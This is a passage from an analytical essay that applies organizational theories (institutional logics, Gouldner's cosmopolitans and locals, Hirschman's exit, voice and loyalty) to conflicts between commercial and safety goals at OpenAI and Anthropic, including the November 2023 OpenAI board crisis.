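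Sometimes the conflict persists and the organization survives anyway. In *Functions of Dysfunction*, Ashforth and Reingen (2014) studied Natura, their name for a food cooperative in a large American city. Over 23 months, one researcher spent more than 300 hours observing its members and writing notes, and interviewed 20 people. Natura had over 2,000 member households, but the core of its governing group was only 20 to 30 people. Most of the persistently active members were either idealists, who cared more about cooperative and environmental values, or pragmatists, who cared more about keeping the store solvent. The two camps fought over the hired manager's authority, the members' discount and the budget of the department that ran member activities.

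A survey of 20 active members confirmed the division. Ashforth and Reingen counted two people as connected only if each named the other as a friend with the same priorities and very similar views. This produced 17 cliques in two clusters, and nobody belonged to both clusters. The two camps were alike in age, sex, race and mix of occupations, so people who were otherwise similar had divided over values. That makes Natura's division different from a faultline, which appears when several differences among members, such as background, role and belief, split them into the same groups. Both camps could quote the bylaws, which promised an efficient business and also put concern for people above profit.

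Natura had the extensive conflict that Besharov and Smith's framework predicts for a contested organization, but it did not break up. Decisions favored one camp and then the other, so neither lost for good, and rituals helped to repair relationships after painful meetings. Each camp directed its anger at the most extreme members of the other, which made it easier to work with the moderates. Idealists and pragmatists also volunteered together and chatted at parties. Nobody was offering the idealists large sums of money to start a rival, which may also have helped. AI researchers do get such offers, so the same amount of fighting could be more dangerous in a lab.

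Digital Divide Data looked at least as likely to fail. Founded in 2001, it hired disadvantaged people in Southeast Asia to do data entry, helped pay for their education, and tried to move them into better jobs. This added costs in an industry with little room for them. Smith and Besharov studied its first ten years through 34 interviews and an archive of over 3,000 documents, relying mainly on 295 of the documents. They judged its social and business missions central and seemingly incompatible, a combination that usually produces extreme conflict. But by 2010 the organization had 500 operators and $2 million in revenue, and by 2015 its revenue exceeded $11 million.

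Smith and Besharov credit two stable features. The leaders held "paradoxical frames", meaning they saw the two missions as both contradicting and depending on each other. The organization also had "guardrails", which were formal structures, leaders' expertise and relationships with outsiders that protected each mission. Within these limits, the leaders kept changing what they did. They concentrated on reaching the most disadvantaged people until 2004, on building a sustainable business from 2005 to 2008, and on expanding the social impact again in 2009 and 2010.

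The study shows that a contested organization can last, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because Smith and Besharov deliberately chose an unusual success. One of them was also a friend of the founder. They interviewed mostly senior leaders, because the tensions seemed to arise at that level, so they could have missed unhappiness among the operators.

### Is the theory circular?

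A skeptic might say that the theory explains nothing, because we infer that the logics were incompatible from the feud and then use their incompatibility to explain it. In the same way, we call an organization aligned because it is peaceful.

Many of the articles in the scoping review report that promotion committees had trouble recognizing or judging scholarly work on teaching, and that some judged it by the standards of research. The review suggests that such schools might be estranged or contested. Both readings fit, because we can't tell from a committee's reluctance how central the school considers teaching or how much people fight about it.

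But the review also suggests the remedy, which is to compare the rules that each logic sets for people. Raynard, drawing on earlier work, distinguishes rules that require, forbid and permit an action. Suppose a product plan requires a lab to release a model in March, and a safety policy forbids releasing it until a test ends in May. The lab can't obey both, but it could if the policy only allowed managers to delay a release.

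A researcher could turn this into a rough measure of incompatibility. She would list twenty decisions that a lab makes regularly, such as releasing a model, publishing a paper or dividing up computing power. For each, she would write down what the commercial plan and the safety policy require, using only documents from before any known dispute. If the two flatly contradict each other on five of the twenty, the lab's incompatibility score is 25%. Ideally she wouldn't know how the lab's disputes had turned out. A colleague would then measure conflict from other evidence, such as joint letters and departures, and they would check whether labs with higher scores had more conflict. If they didn't, that would count against the theory.

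Incompatible rules don't always cause conflict. Raynard argues that conflict also depends on whether the rules apply to the same decisions and whether people already accept which one takes priority. Law and accounting coexisted for a long time because each profession had its own area of work. But in neonatal intensive care, legal rules, medical judgment and the family's wishes can all apply to the same decision about a baby, and conflict typically follows. Vague, unenforced rules also let managers keep both sides content.

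Researchers need to measure centrality separately from conflict. *How Established Organizations Combine Logics to Reconfigure Resources and Adapt to Marketization*, a study of Brazilian religious schools, defines an organization's core as its goals, forms of authority, core technologies and marketing strategy. One can look for a second logic in each of these without knowing whether there is conflict. *Toward a Structural Model of Organizational-Level Institutional Pluralism and Logic Interconnectedness* maps the connections between logics from the language on an organization's website. It would be easy to do the same for AI labs, though a website mostly shows what a company wants outsiders to think.

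Digital Divide Data is some evidence that the theory isn't circular in practice. Smith and Besharov called its missions incompatible even though it thrived, so they weren't using "compatible" to mean just "getting along".

### OpenAI in the four cells

Outsiders can place OpenAI only roughly, because they can't see most of its internal rules. The two logics to compare are commerce and OpenAI's declared mission of making advanced AI safe and beneficial to everyone.

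OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and nothing to sell. In its launch announcement, it encouraged researchers to publish and presented its freedom from financial obligations as an advantage. Commerce had almost no place in its goals or lines of authority and did not conflict with its mission, so OpenAI belongs in the dominant cell. Two other logics, the scientific norm of openness and the concern for safety, were already in tension, although no pressing decision depended on it yet. In January 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

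Donors eventually gave only about $130 million, and OpenAI decided that it needed billions for computing power and staff. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Commerce was now central, since the core research depended on investors' money. But OpenAI had told investors in writing that its duty to its charter came before any obligation to make a profit. It also had hardly any products, so it faced few decisions in which the two could conflict. OpenAI in 2019 therefore fits best in the aligned category.

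That began to change in June 2020, when OpenAI started selling access to its language model GPT-3 and gained customers who might be waiting for a model that a safety researcher wanted to hold back. Members of the group that founded Anthropic left around the end of that year. Citing their departure as proof that the logics had become incompatible would be the circular reasoning that the skeptic complains about.

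The evidence is better after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Microsoft committed billions more in January 2023, and OpenAI had a very popular product to run. In July, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Chips can't serve customers while they run the team's experiments, so OpenAI had promised the same scarce resource to both sides. In December it published a safety framework that forbade releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The promise of computing power is stronger evidence than this rule, which restricted little at first because no model scored that high. Both logics were central and their demands conflicted, which puts OpenAI in the contested cell.

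The framework predicts extensive conflict at OpenAI. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 fits that prediction, though it may have had other causes too. So does a complaint by Jan Leike, a leader of the Superalignment team, who said when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI's next restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have put a public benefit corporation in control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and kept the nonprofit in control. Under the October 2025 arrangement, investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Delaware's attorney general also obtained commitments that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that a committee of the nonprofit could halt a release.

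In Smith and Besharov's terms, these commitments are guardrails. They also settle which logic takes priority, which Raynard expects to reduce conflict, but only for questions that someone has classified as safety questions. Decisions about how many researchers should work on products, or how much computing power each team gets, look like ordinary management rather than safety. The overlap between the two boards weakens the protection further. So OpenAI probably remains in the contested cell, with a somewhat better defense against one logic displacing the other. A stock market listing would add to the pressure by giving managers quarterly results to deliver.

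The largest shift, from aligned to contested, happened between 2019 and 2023, while the legal form stayed the same. Changes in legal form altered who could appoint directors and claim the profits, but the two logics came to bear on the same decisions mostly because of a successful product and the need for computing power.

### The harder case of Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders would presumably put their company in the aligned cell. They have long argued that a developer concerned about safety has to build frontier models to study them and influence its competitors, and that sales pay for this. Both logics are certainly central. The mission appears in the company's legal purpose and in the trust that elects most of the board. Safety researchers study the same models that customers buy, and Anthropic sells those models partly on their trustworthiness.

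Compatibility is harder to judge. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was a "must not" rule, and a competitor's launch could have made it very expensive to obey. By Raynard's test, the company's two logics became more compatible when it weakened the promise in February 2026, even though no model had become safer. A company can move into the aligned cell by weakening what one of its logics requires, and employees who joined because of the old rule might still see the two logics as in conflict.

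Anthropic's decision in November to delay training suggests that the logics still diverge. If the same schedule had served both safety and commerce, the company would have given up nothing by delaying. Its rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to work on the next one is also fairly specific, though the company could drop it.

Pache and Santos's distinction between goals and means makes the placement even more doubtful. In Eldar and Ørberg's view of Anthropic, a dispute over a defense contract is about goals, and each side may have sincere supporters on the staff. Anthropic might therefore have fewer disputes between commercial and safety staff, but the ones it has might be worse.

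Anthropic is probably best placed near the border between aligned and contested. Comparing its internal product schedule with its safety commitments for the same months would show how often its managers could not have kept to both. That would be much more useful than counting how many people have left, which can't settle Anthropic's placement for the same reason that the departures of 2020 couldn't settle OpenAI's.

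## Scientists' professional culture and commercial management

Most researchers at AI labs learned what counts as good work before they took the job, often in university departments where people earn respect by publishing. But their employers need products and keep many results secret. Sociologists saw a similar mismatch in the company laboratories of the 1950s, and many expected it to divide scientists into those loyal to their profession and those loyal to the firm. Later evidence is less clear-cut, but it suggests that scientists can be loyal to both for a long time and gives some idea of what would make them stop.

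### Cosmopolitans and locals

In 1957 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who had studied the staff of a small American college, described two kinds of employee. Cosmopolitans identify mainly with their profession. They care most about their specialized skills and the opinion of colleagues elsewhere, and will leave for a better place to do their work. Locals identify mainly with their employer and want approval and a career there. An organization needs both expertise and loyalty, but in Gouldner's account it tends to get them from different people.

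Suppose an AI lab offers a researcher a promotion to run a product team, while a rival offers her a less senior job with freedom to publish. A local would probably take the promotion, and a cosmopolitan would probably join the rival.

*Scientists in industry* (Kornhauser, 1962) is the best-known account of this problem in companies. Kornhauser and other sociologists of the time expected trouble over research topics, publication, supervision and rewards. On topics, Glaser (1963) quotes a contemporary as saying that the scientist asks "How much do we know about this?" and the businessman asks "What is the value of this to the company?" Publication causes trouble because scientists get credit for a discovery by announcing it, while the firm may profit more by keeping it secret.

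Supervising scientists is awkward because they expect to be judged by people who understand their work, while companies expect employees to follow instructions. According to the review *The Management of Scientific Manpower*, the best supervisors of industrial scientists talk to them often and include them in decisions, without directing them closely or leaving them alone. Rewarding scientists is also a problem because companies usually promote people who do well into management, which takes good scientists away from science.

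Kornhauser's book, subtitled "conflict and accommodation", describes a mixed type of scientist who cared about both company and profession and wanted to see technical results put to use. But most writers of the period treated cosmopolitans and locals as separate groups, and saw the cosmopolitans as a problem for management.

### When the goals match

Glaser found no such division at a large government medical research organization whose purpose was basic research. Glaser used data from a 1952 survey of all 332 resident researchers there, and counted researchers as highly motivated if they gave the "utmost" importance both to freedom to pursue their own ideas and to contributing to basic knowledge. About 56% did.

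The highly motivated researchers were cosmopolitans in some ways, as one would expect. They wanted scientific contacts outside the organization, and they were 15 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to spend at least 21 hours a week on their own research. But they also worked longer weeks overall and were less eager to hand their other duties to someone else, whereas a pure cosmopolitan might have made time for research by neglecting meetings and requests for help. More of them felt a strong sense of belonging to the organization, and they were no more likely to be planning a move.

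Glaser argued that the organization and science had the same goal, so scientists did not have to choose between them. In industrial laboratories, the company's goal conflicted with that of science, so scientists took sides and sociologists classified them accordingly. Both descriptions could be accurate for the organizations they were based on.

The highly motivated researchers were also the ones who worried about any suggestion that the organization might add applied research to its goals. Glaser expected that if it did, some of them would become a distinct group of cosmopolitans, and others would lose a little of their drive and adapt. This was a hypothesis, since the goals had not changed by the time of the survey. But Glaser cited a 1956 study by Paula Brown and Clovis Shepard that traced factions in a research laboratory to a change in its goals.

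Glaser called the work exploratory and the measures crude. Long hours are also doubtful evidence of loyalty, because the organization's promotion board considered how well people did their non-scientific work, which gave ambitious cosmopolitans a selfish reason to do it. The finding that cosmopolitans were no more likely than others to plan to leave is more convincing.

Strain between scientists and managers can also be rare where their goals don't match so well. In *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations* (1965), La Porte looked for seven expected sources of strain between the two groups at an industrial research laboratory and found only two. La Porte gave three likely reasons: the laboratory kept the main roles separate, its scientists and managers had similar backgrounds and attitudes, and it had ways to soften outside demands. Administrators absorbed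 much of the uncertainty, so the scientists' working environment seemed calmer to them than it did to managers.

AI labs share some of these advantages. Many of their leaders are former researchers, who can at least follow a technical objection. But the labs are bad at shielding their scientists from outside pressure. Staff read about the next funding round or a competitor's launch like everyone else, and Anthropic researchers can now check the company's share price at work.

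### Five thousand scientists

Findings from a single laboratory may not apply to others. *Conflicting Logics?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2013) is the best large comparison of industrial and academic scientists. It used a 2003 US government survey of 5,018 research-active scientists with doctorates, about 36% of whom worked in industry and the rest in academia.

| | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
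| Very satisfied with their independence | 51% | 78% |
| Consider independence very important | 61% | 81% |
| Consider salary very important | 47% | 37% |
| Average base salary | $106,081 | $81,326 |
| Published at least one paper in five years | 62% | 92% |
| Applied for at least one patent in five years | 50% | 16% |

All the differences are in the direction Kornhauser would have expected, but they are smaller than the classic claim implies. Half of the industrial scientists were very satisfied with their independence, and most had published. Sauermann and Stephan also estimated the output of similar scientists in academia and industry, each doing applied research with ten years' experience. Their chances of publishing anything did not differ significantly, but the academic would publish more papers and the industrial scientist would be far more likely to apply for a patent.

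Companies also seem to attract people who mind the restrictions less. Among scientists who had finished their doctorates within the previous three years, 60% of those in industry considered independence very important, compared with 74% of those in academia. These scientists had spent little time in their jobs, so their employers probably hadn't changed their views much. *Twins or Strangers?* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2010) cites a survey of graduate students in which those who planned research careers in industry already cared less about independence and publishing than those who hoped to stay in academia.

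The survey measured how satisfied respondents were with their independence, not how much they had, and people who expect little freedom may be satisfied with little. The survey is also more than twenty years old, and its fields included mathematics but not computer science. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about AI researchers, though the sorting process probably applies to them too.

If people who can't tolerate secrecy don't apply to secretive AI labs, secrecy should cause less conflict there than the classic claim suggests. The exception would be employees who joined a lab while it was still open. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 in order to publish, for example, did not choose a secretive employer. This appears to be untested, judging from public information, but a researcher could check whether complaints about secrecy come mainly from early employees.

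### What scientists will give up

Scientists may say they value publishing because they are expected to, so *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) instead examined how much pay they would give up to do it. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral jobs and had more than one job offer, and compared the offers each person received. Firms that did not let employees publish offered about 25% more on average.

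The best scientists can get both higher pay and more freedom, so the trade-off between the two can disappear when we compare different people instead of offers to the same person. In *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011), scientists who were more satisfied with their independence generally earned more. Because this result compares different people, Sauermann and Stephan warned that it doesn't refute Stern. In the final version of his paper, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern again found the trade-off only when the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

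The stronger challenge is that the sample was fairly small and consisted of biologists, many of them probably keen on academic science. If the scientists who choose industry care less about publishing, companies may not need to pay them nearly 25% more to give it up.

The study would be easy to repeat with AI researchers who have offers from two labs, though the comparison would have to include the value of shares as well as salaries. It could also test whether people accept lower pay from a lab whose mission they believe in. If they do, their belief saves the lab money, and the lab could lose that saving if they stop believing. A researcher who gave up a large sum to join a company for its mission has less reason than her colleagues to stay once she thinks the company has abandoned that mission.

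### What this predicts for AI labs

Glaser's argument implies that researchers should feel little conflict between loyalty to their company and loyalty to their profession when they believe the two share a goal. The conflict should grow when people begin to dispute that goal.

A frontier lab resembles Glaser's medical organization for researchers who want to build more capable AI. It shares their goal and has far more computing power than a university. A safety researcher's goals match the lab's less securely, because the match depends on her believing that leading the field serves safety. She could lose that belief while her job, manager and salary stayed the same.

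In Glaser's survey, the people most likely to become a separate group were the committed ones who worked long weeks and felt that they belonged. A manager worried about a split could therefore miss it by looking for people who seem detached and do the minimum. An employee survey that found high morale and devotion to the mission would also be poor evidence that a lab was safe from a split.

A lab can also set off a dispute over its goals without announcing a new goal. Anthropic's leaders could say that weakening the company's promise to pause development changed only the means of reaching its goal, while an employee who joined because of the promise might think the goal itself had changed. By Glaser's argument, there would be more trouble if many of the company's most committed researchers agreed with the employee.

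The closest thing to a test is an interview study on a different subject, AI systems that do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

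Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They differed more on how likely automation was to lead to explosive progress. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly with colleagues and that leaders encouraged this. In universities, discussing it could hurt a career, and one participant said that an academic who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

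The company researchers seem to have thought more like their employers than like academics in the same field. This fits Glaser's account of matching goals, whereas classic cosmopolitans should have thought much like the academics. The sorting that Sauermann and Stephan found could also explain it, and some interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. Or the company researchers may have seen more than the academics had. One former lab employee said that people inside had watched several rounds of skeptical arguments turn out to be false. More skeptical participants replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate when they depend on investors.

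This is a weak test of the prediction. Field and colleagues didn't set out to ask whether people felt loyal to their employer or resented its managers. They interviewed only seven company researchers, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the study's charts. The interviews also took place before the disputes of 2026, so at best they describe the labs during a calmer period. Interviewing the same seven people again would be very useful.

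Gouldner's cosmopolitans looked outside their employer, which for scientists in the 1950s mostly meant looking to universities. AI researchers may look to people at competing labs instead. A researcher could sign a cross-company petition like "Pacing the Frontier" out of professional loyalty without caring what academics thought. The company researchers in the interview study could therefore disagree with academics and still be cosmopolitans.

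### Is AI safety research a profession?

So far "profession" has meant a scientific community with shared standards. Sociologists often use the word more strictly, for occupations such as medicine. Doctors share a long training, help control who may practice, and answer to a code of conduct. They also have a recognized jurisdiction, meaning work that others accept as theirs. Safety researchers can currently claim very little of this. If they could claim all of it, they would have an authority of their own in a dispute with management.

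AI safety researchers have the beginnings of a common training. The ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS), which funded the interview study, prepares people for research on AI safety. But a lab can hire a safety researcher who has not attended MATS and has no particular degree.

Employers control who enters alignment research. Anthropic recently transferred capabilities staff to alignment and other projects, whereas a hospital couldn't turn its administrators into surgeons by reassigning them. The transfer may well have been good for safety, and many of those moved were probably well qualified.

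Computing associations publish general codes of ethics, and many safety researchers have strong informal norms about what an honest test looks like. A safety researcher who approves a model she privately thinks is dangerous may lose her friends' respect, but she has no professional license that could be revoked.

Jurisdiction is probably the most important of these for power inside a company. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that occupations compete for it in law, public opinion and the workplace. Safety researchers have had some success with the public, since journalists regularly ask them whether a new model is dangerous. They have a partial claim in the workplace, where a group like OpenAI's safety advisers can recommend but not decide. Their claim is weakest in law. Many places require a licensed engineer's signature before a large bridge can be built, but there is no equivalent requirement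 for a frontier model.

AI safety research is more accurately described as a subculture with some of the values of a profession than as a profession. This makes a researcher's refusal much less powerful than a licensed professional's. If a licensed engineer won't approve a bridge, the company has to find another who will risk their own license, but if a safety researcher won't approve a model, a manager can ask someone else or overrule her. Her influence after that depends largely on how much the company needs her.

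A license does not guarantee independent judgment. Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed when they approved the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Professionals who depend on one large client or employer can find reasons to agree with it.

The lack of a clear boundary has an advantage for people who want a lab to be more careful. If only a licensed group could work on safety, other researchers might treat it as somebody else's job. As things are, a faction that wants more caution can recruit from the whole technical staff, and some capabilities researchers have resigned in protest.

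For now, AI researchers' scarcity gives them much of the leverage that a license would. La Porte suggested that managers who depend on scientists relax the usual bureaucratic controls, and AI labs depend heavily on their researchers. But the labs are trying to automate research. A professor in the study by Field and colleagues expected that companies would eventually need far fewer researchers, and told the interviewers, "You become irrelevant." Safety researchers lack the kind of legal authority that doctors would keep even if there were too many of them. If they want a formal right to stop a release, they would probably have a better chance of getting it while the labs still find them hard to replace.

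## Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty

A safety researcher whose manager overrules her can keep arguing or leave. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) asks how people choose between the two and how their choice affects the organization. The book grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which were losing business to trucks even on long routes where rail should have had the advantage. The loss of customers didn't push the railways to improve, contrary to what most economists would have expected. Hirschman concluded that competition was partly to blame. Public money covered the losses, so the railways had little need to win customers back, and the shippers who switched to trucks were the ones who would otherwise have complained most.

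### The argument of 1970

Hirschman assumed that any organization sometimes gets worse at providing what its customers or members want, and that it could often recover if its managers noticed in time. People can alert the managers through exit (leaving) or voice (speaking up to try to change things). Economists of the time mostly studied exit. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted parents to "express their views about schools directly" by moving their children to another school. Hirschman replied that saying what they think would be more direct.

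A company with many competitors can detect exit by watching its sales, and a monopoly will hear voice from customers who have nowhere else to go. Both signals can fail when there are only a few competitors. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, angry customers can keep switching among them, and each company gains about as many customers as it loses. The same could happen with a handful of AI labs. Researchers unhappy about safety could keep moving from one lab to another, while executives notice only that hiring is competitive.

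Hirschman's most famous worry is that when a product gets worse, the first customers to leave may be those who care most about quality, provided they can find something better. A price rise, by contrast, first drives away the customers who hardly wanted the product. Parents who care a lot about education are the first to move their children from a declining public school to a private one, and they are also the parents who would have organized the others. Imagine that ten of a lab's 100 researchers make nearly all the objections to risky releases. If eight of them leave, the lab loses 8% of its researchers and perhaps 80% of its objections, and its managers might even find it more pleasant to run.

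This worry applies only if there is somewhere better to go. Once Anthropic existed, an OpenAI researcher worried about safety could move to a lab that offered similar work and a stronger public commitment to safety. An Anthropic researcher with the same concern has no obviously better frontier lab to join. So Hirschman's theory predicts that the people who care most about safety at OpenAI will leave fairly early, while their counterparts at Anthropic will stay and argue for longer.

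Loyalty is an attachment to an organization that makes members slower to leave when it declines, which gives them time to try to fix it through voice. Hirschman noticed that loyalty is most useful where it looks least rational, between organizations that closely resemble each other, because leaving is so easy there that few people would otherwise complain. Two AI labs in the same city with similar pay and projects fit this description fairly well.

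But managers can ignore people who will never leave. Voice is more effective when the speaker could credibly leave, so the ideal critic is attached enough to try persuasion first, but not so attached that she would never go. The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder extended this argument in a 2017 formal model, in which a government gives way only to citizens whom it needs and who could credibly leave, and these citizens don't even have to speak. They give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Successive governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad. A lab's most valuable researchers may have this kind of influence, which would leave no letter or resignation for outsiders to find.

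The model assumes that people who want the same thing have already organized. But easy exit can make organizing harder. People who can't leave have more reason to fight, and people who have worked together for years find it easier to trust each other. Frequent moves between labs probably give individual researchers leverage but weaken the ties they would need to act together.

Hirschman also saw that some people can't fully exit. A customer who returns a bad car is rid of it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman thought this could keep people in an organization too long. If the organization might do something terrible, its members can come to believe they have to stay to prevent the worst, and this belief grows stronger as things get worse. He had in mind the Vietnam War, when several American officials privately opposed the bombing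 but hardly any resigned in public protest. The White House gave doubters an accepted role, and President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubter could feel he had done his duty, and his colleagues could easily discount his objections because they knew what he was going to say.

### One researcher's choice in numbers

Suppose a researcher is choosing between staying silent, speaking up and leaving her lab. Staying silent is worth 10 to her, in arbitrary units. Speaking up loses her 1 in time and goodwill but has a 20% chance of producing a change she values at 8, so its expected value is 10 − 1 + (0.2 × 8), or 10.6. A job elsewhere is worth 12, but she is loyal to her lab and leaving would feel like a loss of 3, so exit is worth 9. She therefore speaks up, since that option has the highest value.

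If she stops feeling loyal, exit is worth the full 12 and she leaves. If she stays loyal but her chance of success falls to 5%, speaking up is worth only 9.4 and she stays silent. The expected gain exceeds what she loses by speaking only if her chance is above 12.5%. At 5%, her manager could easily think she is contented, because she is quiet and isn't looking for another job.

She could also leave and say why in public. Suppose that a public statement leaves her worse off by another 2, because it carries legal risk and may make future employers wary, but has a 40% chance of bringing about the same change. For a loyal researcher, leaving publicly is then worth 9 − 2 + (0.4 × 8), or 10.2.

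| | Stay silent | Speak up inside | Leave quietly | Leave with a public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, 20% chance of success inside | 10 | 10.6 | 9 | 10.2 |
| Not loyal, 20% chance of success inside | 10 | 10.6 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Loyal, 5% chance of success inside | 10 | 9.4 | 9 | 10.2 |

With this option available, the loyal researcher who has no real hope of persuading her managers resigns publicly instead of keeping quiet. Managers who make internal criticism pointless may therefore get public criticism. But a 40% chance that her statement works is a generous estimate, and if she thought the chance was below 37.5%, she would keep quiet.

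The calculation also assumes that she still cares what the lab does after she has left. A researcher who wanted better working hours would gain nothing from a reform made after she left, but one who thinks the lab might help cause a catastrophe would still get nearly all of the benefit, because leaving the lab wouldn't protect her from the catastrophe. We should therefore expect more public resignations over the dangers of AI than over ordinary grievances.

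### Amendments and tests

Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, objected that exit and voice are separate decisions, not alternatives, so people can also speak while leaving, or stay and say nothing. The order matters too. Suppose the researcher without loyalty speaks up first and leaves quietly if nothing changes. She has a 20% chance of ending up with 18 and an 80% chance of falling back on the job worth 12. Subtracting 1 for speaking up gives an expected value of 12.2, slightly more than the 12 she would get by leaving quietly at once, so even without loyalty she might complain before she goes. If the other job offer would expire while she waited, she probably wouldn't speak up first.

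This point is compatible with Hirschman's later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), which describes the two responses as "not mutually exclusive".

Barry also criticized loyalty as an "ad hoc equation-filler". If we judge people's loyalty by whether they stayed or left, it can't explain their choice. The loyalty cost of 3 in the example has the same weakness unless someone measures it before the researcher decides. One way to measure it would be to ask employees how much extra pay they would need to do the same job at a competitor.

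Hirschman made a larger revision in 1993, after the collapse of East Germany. For decades, emigration to the West had removed many of the regime's likely critics, as the 1970 book would predict. But in 1989 thousands left through Hungary, and their departure helped bring others onto the streets at home, some chanting that they were staying. Exit had strengthened voice because so many people left so visibly that those who stayed could see they weren't alone in their discontent and that the regime was losing control.

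Other researchers added a fourth response, neglect, in which people stay but stop making an effort. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and colleagues used it in a 1982 study of couples, and Dan Farrell applied it to employees the next year. They also redefined loyalty, which Hirschman had treated as an attachment, as the behavior of waiting patiently for things to improve. Neglect and patient waiting both look like silence from outside. A lab's executives would want to tell them apart, because a safety researcher who has stopped trying might still run every required test, but carelessly.

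*Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) tested the four responses in three studies. Employees who had been satisfied with their jobs, or had invested a lot in them, were more likely to speak up or wait and less likely to leave or neglect their work. *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* (Rusbult and Lowery) found the same pattern in a 1979 survey of US federal employees. Unvested shares at an AI lab are an investment of this kind. They should discourage leaving and, by these results, should also make an unhappy employee more likely to speak up.

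The 1988 studies also found that good alternatives elsewhere encouraged both exit and voice. Hirschman had expected alternatives to have two opposing effects on voice, since they tempt critics to leave but also make managers listen to them. In these studies the second effect seems to have been stronger. AI researchers have excellent alternatives, so we should expect a lot of both leaving and complaining at the same labs.

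Michael Withey and William Cooper ran a harder test of the theory in 1989 by following employees over time. They tried to predict each person's response from what the person stood to lose by it, how likely it was to work, and how attractive the organization was. They predicted exit and neglect better than voice, which limits the theory's use for forecasting dissent. One likely reason is that speaking up depends on whether somebody will listen, which a questionnaire about the employee can't fully measure. They also found that people who scored high on loyalty often seemed stuck in their jobs rather than supportive of their employer.

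In a survey of more than 800 managers, those who thought their employer had broken its promises to them were more likely to leave, complain and neglect their work. Such promises usually concern things like pay and promotion, but weakening a safety pledge may have the same effect on people who joined a lab because of that pledge.

In *Exit, voice and loyalty*, Dowding, John and colleagues (2000) reviewed the research that Hirschman's book had inspired in the thirty years since it appeared, and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They blamed the simplicity of the scheme, which hides several kinds of exit, voice and loyalty that researchers need to separate before they can test anything. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI illustrates the problem, because how we interpret it depends heavily on what the employees were loyal to.

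### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. By Monday Microsoft had offered both men jobs, and employees were circulating a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. The signers said they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and by Wednesday Altman had his job back.

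The letter was the second act of voice in the crisis. The first was a complaint about Altman by other executives. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director during the crisis, described it in an October 2025 deposition for Musk v. OpenAI. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He didn't show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear.

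This fits the worked example fairly well. Sutskever kept quiet while he thought complaining would fail, and acted when changes to the board improved his chances. But he gave this account two years later and had good reason to make the delay sound deliberate.

Sutskever was much less successful at predicting how the staff would react. He testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer the firing, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either. He had helped found the company and worked there for eight years, so if he could misjudge employees' loyalties so badly, outsiders should be modest about their own guesses.

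The staff's threat met both conditions of Clark, Golder and Golder's model. The board needed the employees, since OpenAI would have been worth little without them, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave and expect to keep most of their colleagues and projects. It is less clear whether they would have left. Business Insider reported that December that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft. But they only had to convince four directors that they would go, and the directors had a few days to decide and could lose the whole company if they guessed wrong.

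The employees may well have been loyal to Altman, to their colleagues, or to both. They weren't loyal to the nonprofit board, OpenAI's highest legal authority, since they were threatening to abandon it. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and joined his company, but researchers didn't rush to accept. This suggests that they wanted to stay together, or at least to see first whether they could win.

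Employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. An employee who cared only about the sale would have signed the same letter as one devoted to Altman, so the letter doesn't show how many there were of each.

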